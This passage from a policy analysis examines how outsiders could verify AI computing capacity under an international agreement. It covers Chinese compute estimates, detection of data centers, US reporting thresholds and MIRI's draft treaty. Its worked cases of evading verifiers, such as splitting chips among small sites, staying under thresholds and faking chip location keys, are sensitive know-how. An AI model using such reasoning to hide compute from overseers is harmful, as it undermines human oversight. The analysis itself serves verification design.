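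The three figures are close, but the two outside estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data for several types of chip. ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude. The official total may leave out smuggled chips or include old, little-used ones.

Even figures from within China differ by more than the capacity of a large site. According to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast growth of 87.9% in 2026, to 2,576.5 EFLOPS. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 219 fewer than the National Data Administration's figure. In 16-bit format, the difference is about 221,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier could not use either total to rule out an undeclared site of that size.

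### The sites behind the totals

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of individual Chinese sites, such as Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Huawei's Wuhu site brings the estimate to about 134,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the official September total if that total is measured in 16-bit operations.

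Analysts followed Horinger from the first land clearing in October 2023. They judged Building 1 to be operating in June 2025 because it was complete and colored streaks in the satellite image showed that cooling fans were turning. In March 2026, they saw water vapor above some of the cooling towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, the fans at Building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside. They excluded the campus's northern zone partly because it had too little cooling equipment for AI work.

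The chip count is less certain. For a building still under construction, Epoch AI multiplies a reported capacity of 100,000 AI chips by 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider district. Images of the fans cannot confirm that percentage.

Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips need more power for the same computing. A 10-megawatt site at Horinger's ratio would have about 4,800 H100-equivalents. If analysts can reliably recognize sites only down to about 10 megawatts, they should be able to find smaller amounts of computing where the chips are less efficient.

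Many more Chinese sites have been listed than outsiders have examined closely. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. According to Interfax, 52 sites had more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026. If each had exactly 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, together they would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the official total. The rest could be in larger clusters at the same sites or spread across hundreds of smaller sites.

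China's government probably knows much more about this distribution than outsiders do. The National Data Administration says that a national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, some of which may not be AI sites. The industry ministry also says it has achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If China joined an agreement, these records could help it prepare a declaration, but other countries would still need a way to check for omissions.

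A complete list of sites in China would also leave out the computing capacity that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they can use about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign cloud services, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

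The delay between China and Malaysia would hardly matter for training if all the training chips were together in Johor, though ChinaTalk cites latency as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers can train large models on these chips. As at Memphis, satellite images would not show who was using the Johor site.

### How outsiders might find undeclared sites

Satellite imagery works best when analysts already know a site's location. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, the press or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. If it knows only the city or county, analysts search the area by hand. They found Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany while looking for one of Meta's. In China they often have fewer visual clues, because a rectangular building may cover the substation that would be visible at an American site.

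Heat-sensing satellites might help to count running turbines and could also show whether a suspected site is operating. The satellite company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of its satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. More frequent images would help to track changes over time, but many kinds of building can have warm roofs.

Power records become less useful for finding data centers as sites get smaller. A new load of 130 megawatts may require a substation and changes to the local grid. Epoch AI has found planned data centers using announcements by MISO, the grid operator for much of the US Midwest. But a 10-megawatt load could belong to a factory, so even an investigator with a utility's full customer list would need a reason to suspect a particular customer.

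**Suppliers' and customs records** depend much less on the size of the destination. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling. At Epoch AI's usual figure of $26 billion per gigawatt of servers and networks, that sum would buy about 120 megawatts of equipment. The discrepancy would be the same whether the servers went to one large building or to dozens of small ones, and the customs figures would not identify any of the buildings.

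Estimates of smuggling can also change abruptly. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of an alleged $2.6 billion scheme by executives at Supermicro, a server maker. This single case added 72,000 H100-equivalents to the estimate, almost as much computing as Horinger has.

Chip custody records would list, by serial number, each site a chip passed through from the factory to its current location. A missing chip would leave a gap in the records even if it went to a very small site. Sales estimates are too imprecise to replace these records, because a 1 percent error in a world total of 34 million H100-equivalents is 340,000. Records that began today would miss chips already sold, unless their owners registered them. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, the chips now in use would be only a ninth of the total after two years,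 but they would still amount to about 34 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had failed or been retired.

Whistleblowers can come from sites of any size. A large project has more people in one place who might report it. Thirteen small projects probably involve more landlords, electricians and suppliers in total, but each of them may know about only one building. Someone who manages purchases or payments for the whole group could reveal far more than a technician at a single site.

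**Intelligence services** can follow organizations as well as buildings. In the nuclear cases, foreign intelligence found Fordow despite its small size. For AI, analysts can also estimate a country's computing capacity from the models its developers release. A second ChinaTalk article estimates the computing China needs to train and serve its models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity abroad. If the models clearly needed more computing than a country had declared, its declaration would be incomplete, however small the missing sites were. This method would not work for models that developers kept secret.

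### One site of 130 megawatts or thirteen of 10

An H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts. An operator could house them at one 130-megawatt site or at thirteen 10-megawatt sites with about 7,700 chips each.

Suppose that a verifier has a 95 percent chance of discovering the large site and an independent 10 percent chance of discovering each small one. These probabilities are assumptions, and no study has measured them. The chance of finding at least one small site is then:

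1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 75 percent

Splitting the chips among thirteen small sites therefore lowers the chance that the verifier finds any of them from 95 to 75 percent. It lowers the average number of chips found much more, from 95,000 to about 10,000, because the verifier would find only 1.3 of the sites on average. The chance of finding more than half of the sites is about one in 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent chance of finding each site. If that chance were 5 percent, the verifier would find at least one site about 49 percent of the time. If it were 20 percent, the verifier would find at least one 95 percent of the time, the same as for the large site.

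The discoveries may not be independent either. The thirteen buildings might share a design that analysts don't recognize. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the search method fails entirely on that design, and a 50 percent chance that it finds each site with a probability of 20 percent. The overall chance for each site is still 10 percent, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 75 to 47 percent.

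A connection between the sites can also help the verifier. If the same company supplied all thirteen, its delivery records could lead the verifier from the first site to the rest. Without such a lead, a verifier who found 7,700 chips at one site would not know whether there were twelve more sites or none, and might close the case after finding less than a tenth of the violation.

False alarms are another problem, because many ordinary buildings use about 10 megawatts. If a search covered 1,000 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent, it would produce ten false leads for every 1.3 real sites. Inspectors would need the right to visit a flagged building, or some other evidence, before they could confirm that it was a real site.

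The thirteen sites would be enough for serving users, which needs little communication between sites. Training a single model as well as one cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 24 such sites, even with low-communication training, given the efficiency loss that Epoch AI extrapolates. The chance of finding at least one of them would then be 92 percent.

### Does oversight move computing elsewhere?

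If inspectors watched only large campuses, some developers might move their work to smaller sites or to other countries. Computing has already moved for several other reasons, so a move should not be assumed to be a response to oversight.

Power shortages and cost help explain some well-known location decisions, such as Microsoft's choice of Atlanta for its second Fairwater site and the dropped expansion at Abilene. Neither case shows a developer avoiding inspection, but a verifier who saw only the change of location could easily mistake it for evasion.

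Export controls are a closer comparison. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies now have access to large clusters in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk points out that this largely defeats the purpose of the controls, which restrict remote use weakly or not at all.

The comparison is imperfect because export controls forbid a purchase, whereas a declaration rule would only require a company to report one. An honest company would have much less reason to move in response to a reporting rule than to a ban. But a company that planned to break the rules would have a strong reason to avoid inspection, so the behavior of honest companies might be a poor guide to the risk.

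Smuggling estimates do not show how strongly companies respond to export controls. ChinaTalk cites a median estimate of 140,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024, from an earlier study by the think tank CNAS, and gives its own median estimate of 312,000 for 2025. It partly attributes the increase to a US ban on sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. However, its simulation assumes that the ban increased smuggling, so the result cannot confirm that effect. Newer chips were also more powerful. If all the chips smuggled in 2025 had been Nvidia B200s, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the total would have been about 125,000 chips, fewer than in 2024.

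Developers also have commercial reasons to keep building large sites. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI. Developers would give up the advantages of these sites only if an inspection rule were burdensome or violating it were very valuable.

No international inspection regime for AI data centers exists yet, so past moves cannot show how developers would respond to one. If one began, researchers could look for a sudden increase in sites just below its reporting threshold, or in countries outside the agreement where power was no cheaper and chips no easier to buy.

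## Rules and draft agreements that define what must be declared

A company whose sites fall below a reporting threshold has nothing to declare, so the threshold's level and wording matter a great deal. The United States set a threshold in 2023 that applied to data centers without requiring companies to move their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement under which governments would move nearly all AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor, so the rule itself would concentrate the chips.

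### The American threshold

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, set conditions that applied until the department chose others:

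- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Their theoretical maximum was 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Developers also had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the reporting threshold would take 11.6 days to perform that many operations at peak speed, or about 39 days at 30 percent of peak. A developer could therefore train such a model on a cluster slightly too small to report, but would still have to report the model.

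Commerce surveyed the developers it knew of in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system that September. The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would require companies to send a quarterly notice covering their plans for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total.

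The proposal dropped the words about co-location and raised the network speed threshold to over 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that companies should count operations "without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles the peak speed that Nvidia advertises.

Both texts mainly covered whoever had the cluster, rather than whoever used it. At Abilene, Oracle would have had to report as the owner of the chips. It is less clear whether Anthropic "possesses" the chips it rents at Colossus 1. If it does not, Commerce might have learned of the change of user there only if Anthropic had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The topics Commerce listed for follow-up questions all concerned models, though it could have added others. Biden's order went further for foreign customers, directing Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud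 providers to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

### Converting the threshold into chips

Neither text names a number format, although the choice changes the threshold by a factor of two. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones:

16-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

8-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 51,000 H100s

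The 2023 order did not rule out counting sparsity, which would lower the 8-bit figure to about 25,000. Companies that wanted to avoid reporting would presumably have counted in 16-bit operations.

The table applies both thresholds to Epoch AI's recent estimates. It assumes every chip is half as fast in 16-bit format, which is only roughly true. Horinger is in China and included only for its size.

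| Site | H100-equivalents | Above 51,000 (8-bit) | Above 101,000 (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI-Oracle campus, Abilene | 1,019,000 | Yes | Yes |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 446,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Google Papillion | 101,000 | Yes | Too close to call |
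| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | Yes | No |
| AWS building with 30,000 Trainium chips | 18,000 | No | No |
| 10-megawatt site with H100s | 7,700 | No | No |

All the famous campuses would have been well above the threshold, and so would most of Google's shared sites. New Carlisle shows why "single datacenter" needed a definition. Its 18 buildings average about 45,000 H100-equivalents, so Amazon might have had no cluster to report if it had treated every building as a separate data center. Each of Oracle's buildings at Abilene has 127,000 H100-equivalents and would have qualified on its own.

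A threshold of this size could also have missed a lot of computing. If the 18 million H100-equivalents outside Epoch AI's database were spread evenly over 360 sites of 50 megawatts, each site would have 50,000, just under the 8-bit threshold.

### How a split site would fare

Under the 2023 order, chips in different data centers did not count together, so a company that divided 100,000 H100s among thirteen sites would have had no clusters to report. Under the 2024 proposal, the thirteen sites would have formed one cluster if links of over 300 gigabits per second joined them, at least when the company counted in 8-bit operations.

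Ordinary training of a very large model would need such links. But with low-communication training, the company could have trained one model across all thirteen sites over slower links and again had no cluster to report. Only the 10²⁶ threshold for models could then have required it to report.

The proposal's higher network speed threshold would also have created a gap inside a single data center. Two halls with 40,000 H100s each, joined by a 200-gigabit-per-second link, formed one reportable cluster under the order if the company counted 8-bit operations. The proposal would have treated them as two clusters, each too small to report.

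Microsoft could have disputed whether its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta counted as one cluster or two. The proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", while Commerce's explanation of it mentions only "networking", and a wide-area network links the two sites. Each site is far above the threshold, so Microsoft would have had to report them either way.

### What became of the American rules

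President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of the relevant law. A later order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review all government actions taken under the revoked order. The Commerce rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. Commerce had also relied on the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the government demand information from industry, so revoking the order did not necessarily remove the legal power to ask for such reports.

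In July 2025, Trump signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that defines AI data centers by power, as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. The order is meant to speed up construction, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) mentions loans, grants and tax incentives.

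A threshold in megawatts would suit outside verifiers, who can estimate power more easily than computing capacity. But it would exempt more computing as chips improved. If all the power went to computing equipment, 100 megawatts would support about 48,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio but 220,000 with Rubin chips.

Domestic reports would be of little use to a foreign verifier unless the government shared them, and Commerce promised to keep its reports confidential.

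### A draft agreement with a threshold of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold for models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from inspectors from the United States and China.

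To enforce these limits, the draft would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold about 6,300 times smaller than the American one. A single Nvidia rack with 72 GB200 chips would exceed that threshold, as would three servers with eight H100s each in the same building.

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
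| What makes chips one cluster | Same data center and links over 100 Gbps | Links over 300 Gbps | Same location, links over 25 Gbps, or working together |
| Who reports | Companies and individuals | Companies and individuals, including US firms' foreign branches | Governments |
| How often | No fixed schedule | Quarterly | At least every 90 days |

The draft avoids the problem with number formats by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives an H100 the same score in either format. It also sets a limit on memory, so that owners cannot stay below the threshold by using slow chips that hold large models.

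The words "working together" matter most for a split site. Under that wording, thirteen sites training one model would count as a single cluster, however slow their links. Even one participant in the Covenant-72B run, with about 20 H100-equivalents, would have crossed the threshold alone.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a prohibited training run on that many chips would be slow. At half their peak speed in 8-bit format, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But 24 sets of 16 could reach 10²⁴ in a month if they worked together efficiently, and at the 2025 price of about $500,000 per set, all 24 would cost about $12 million. Linking them would break the rule, but someone would have to detect the link. This is one reason the draft would also restrict research on decentralized training.

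Better algorithms would weaken any threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A site with 1,200 H100s would use less than 2 megawatts. The draft would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

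### How chips would move into declared facilities

The draft gives each government 120 days from its entry into force to find the clusters in its territory and bring them into declared facilities. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Owners report their clusters, and the government compares the reports with chip makers' sales records.
2. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are, under private ownership, if it is possible to secure them and install monitoring.
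3. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents move their chips into a manageable number of secure facilities. They keep ownership and use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.
4. The government submits a register with the location, type, number and connections of the chips, along with their serial numbers where available.
5. After that, every transfer needs approval and at least 14 days' notice. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

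Sites with between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents would presumably stay or move depending on how easily inspectors could secure them. People and companies could keep sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents at home or in an office, provided they did not combine them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales for signs that someone was assembling a larger cluster.

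The 120-day deadline looks very tight for the third step. If one million H100s had to move, they would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power, more than Oracle's eight buildings at Abilene use for computing. By its own account, xAI took 122 days to build the first stage of Colossus 1, which held a tenth as many chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation could take longer than finding the chips, because governments might first have to build more data center space.

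They also describe a staged version, which would monitor sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could start with the easiest sites, but the owners of small clusters would have more time to hide them.

Governments would also aim to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, so many shared facilities would resemble dedicated campuses. The draft compares this with the START I nuclear treaty of 1991, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Scher and colleagues concede that separating the equipment might be more inconvenient than monitoring mixed sites.

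### Monitoring inside a declared site

Inspectors would first match the chips to the register. Cameras would then show whether anyone added or removed servers between counts. Power sensors would show how hard the chips were working, and network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would show how much data the chips were exchanging. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification suggests that inspectors could study samples of a site's work to learn which patterns of power and traffic indicate harmless use.

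The operator would also declare what the chips were doing, and inspectors could repeat some of that work to check the declaration. The inspectorate could also limit the speed of connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips on slow connections could still run models for users but could not do large-scale training. The limit would do little to restrict reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication between chips.

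The ban at 10²⁴ operations would make monitoring a gigawatt campus very demanding. The chips at Abilene could in theory perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 minutes, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit format. If inspectors could not account for 1 percent of the campus's computing, that 1 percent could add up to a prohibited run every 28 hours. The same percentage would take about four months to add up to a prohibited run at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or at Abilene if the limit were 10²⁶ operations.

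Staff interviews would provide evidence that does not depend on sensors. In the draft, the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, sometimes with an official from the researcher's country present. Auditors could work inside high-risk organizations, and whistleblowers could receive asylum.

### Which costs depend on the number of sites

Concentrating chips makes some of this work cheaper. If Abilene's 400-hectare tract were square, its fence would be 8 kilometers long. The same area divided into 40 equal squares would need about 51 kilometers of fence. Inspectors would also travel less and could share offices and equipment. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, 40 sites would need 80 inspectors, while one large campus would probably need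 more than two but far fewer than 80.

Other verification requirements depend on the number of chips, wherever they are. With one power sensor for every server of eight chips, 400,000 chips would need 50,000 sensors. If inspectors repeated 1 percent of the chips' work, they would need the equivalent of 4,000 trusted chips. The amount of data to analyze would also stay the same if the chips were split among several sites. Interviews depend on the number of researchers, not on the number of chips or sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers.

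A simple formula shows when concentration saves money:

annual cost = (cost per site × number of sites) + (cost per chip × number of chips)

No published prices exist for such a system, so these figures are only illustrative. If monitoring cost $5 million a year for each site and $50 for each chip, covering 400,000 chips would cost $25 million on one campus and $220 million across 40 sites. At $1,000 per chip, the totals would be $405 million and $600 million. Concentration would save $195 million in both cases, but that is almost 90 percent of the 40-site cost in the first case and about a third in the second. The saving is therefore proportionally smaller when inspectors need to monitor individual chips more closely.

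### Equipment that is not ready

MIRI considers visits, chip counts and cameras usable almost immediately. Devices that would let inspectors leave the site need more development. A chip's rough location could be verified by timing its replies to several servers, because the delay limits how far away it can be. But a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to fake the location. Existing chips with protected areas for running approved code may not withstand a determined government either.

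Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip security good enough for an international agreement would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. A year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought another two to five years was still realistic. They think adding the security devices to existing chips could take one or two more years, if governments already knew where the chips were. The usual methods of classifying computing work from power use and network traffic are hard to make reliable against someone trying to evade them.

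In the meantime, inspectors would have to stay on site. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to switch those chips off. Inspectors can check that chips are off much more easily than they can check what running chips are doing, because idle cables and near-zero power readings need little interpretation.

Large campuses suit this kind of inspection, but MIRI shares the concern that monitoring only those campuses would push violators toward small sites. It recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers do not train AI and chips pass through a few companies.

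### Secrecy, security and concentrated power

Companies and governments could object that inspectors might steal trade secrets or military information. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement could lead to leaks. It would let inspectors see training code and data only under supervision, with a record of what they viewed, and would forbid them to take storage devices away. Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

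That concession would be hard to make safely. A government could most easily hide a prohibited run at a site that foreigners rarely enter, and the automatic devices that would have to replace inspectors there are the least developed. Scher and colleagues worry instead that other countries might consider the exceptions unfair.

The draft's rule for suspicious sites has a similar weakness. A "challenge inspection" would give inspectors access within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's governing council approved it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

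Concentrating chips also makes them easier to attack, and the register would give both the United States and China a full list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because the threat of other countries disabling the chips of any government that broke the agreement might deter governments from breaking it. They cite START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear weapons. But a government that feared a surprise attack might keep some chips off the register.

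A government could also expel the inspectors and immediately start training on an intact campus. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay such an attempt by a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI, and are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

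Government supervision of AI chips could also help authoritarian rulers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralized chips and the tracking of researchers, and they suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the current course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it.

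This reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic near-term prospect. It also compares governments with companies, and barely covers the power that the United States and China would gain over everyone else. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions, and a developer in any member country would need approval from both countries' inspectors for a run above 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s could complete that many operations in a little over a week.
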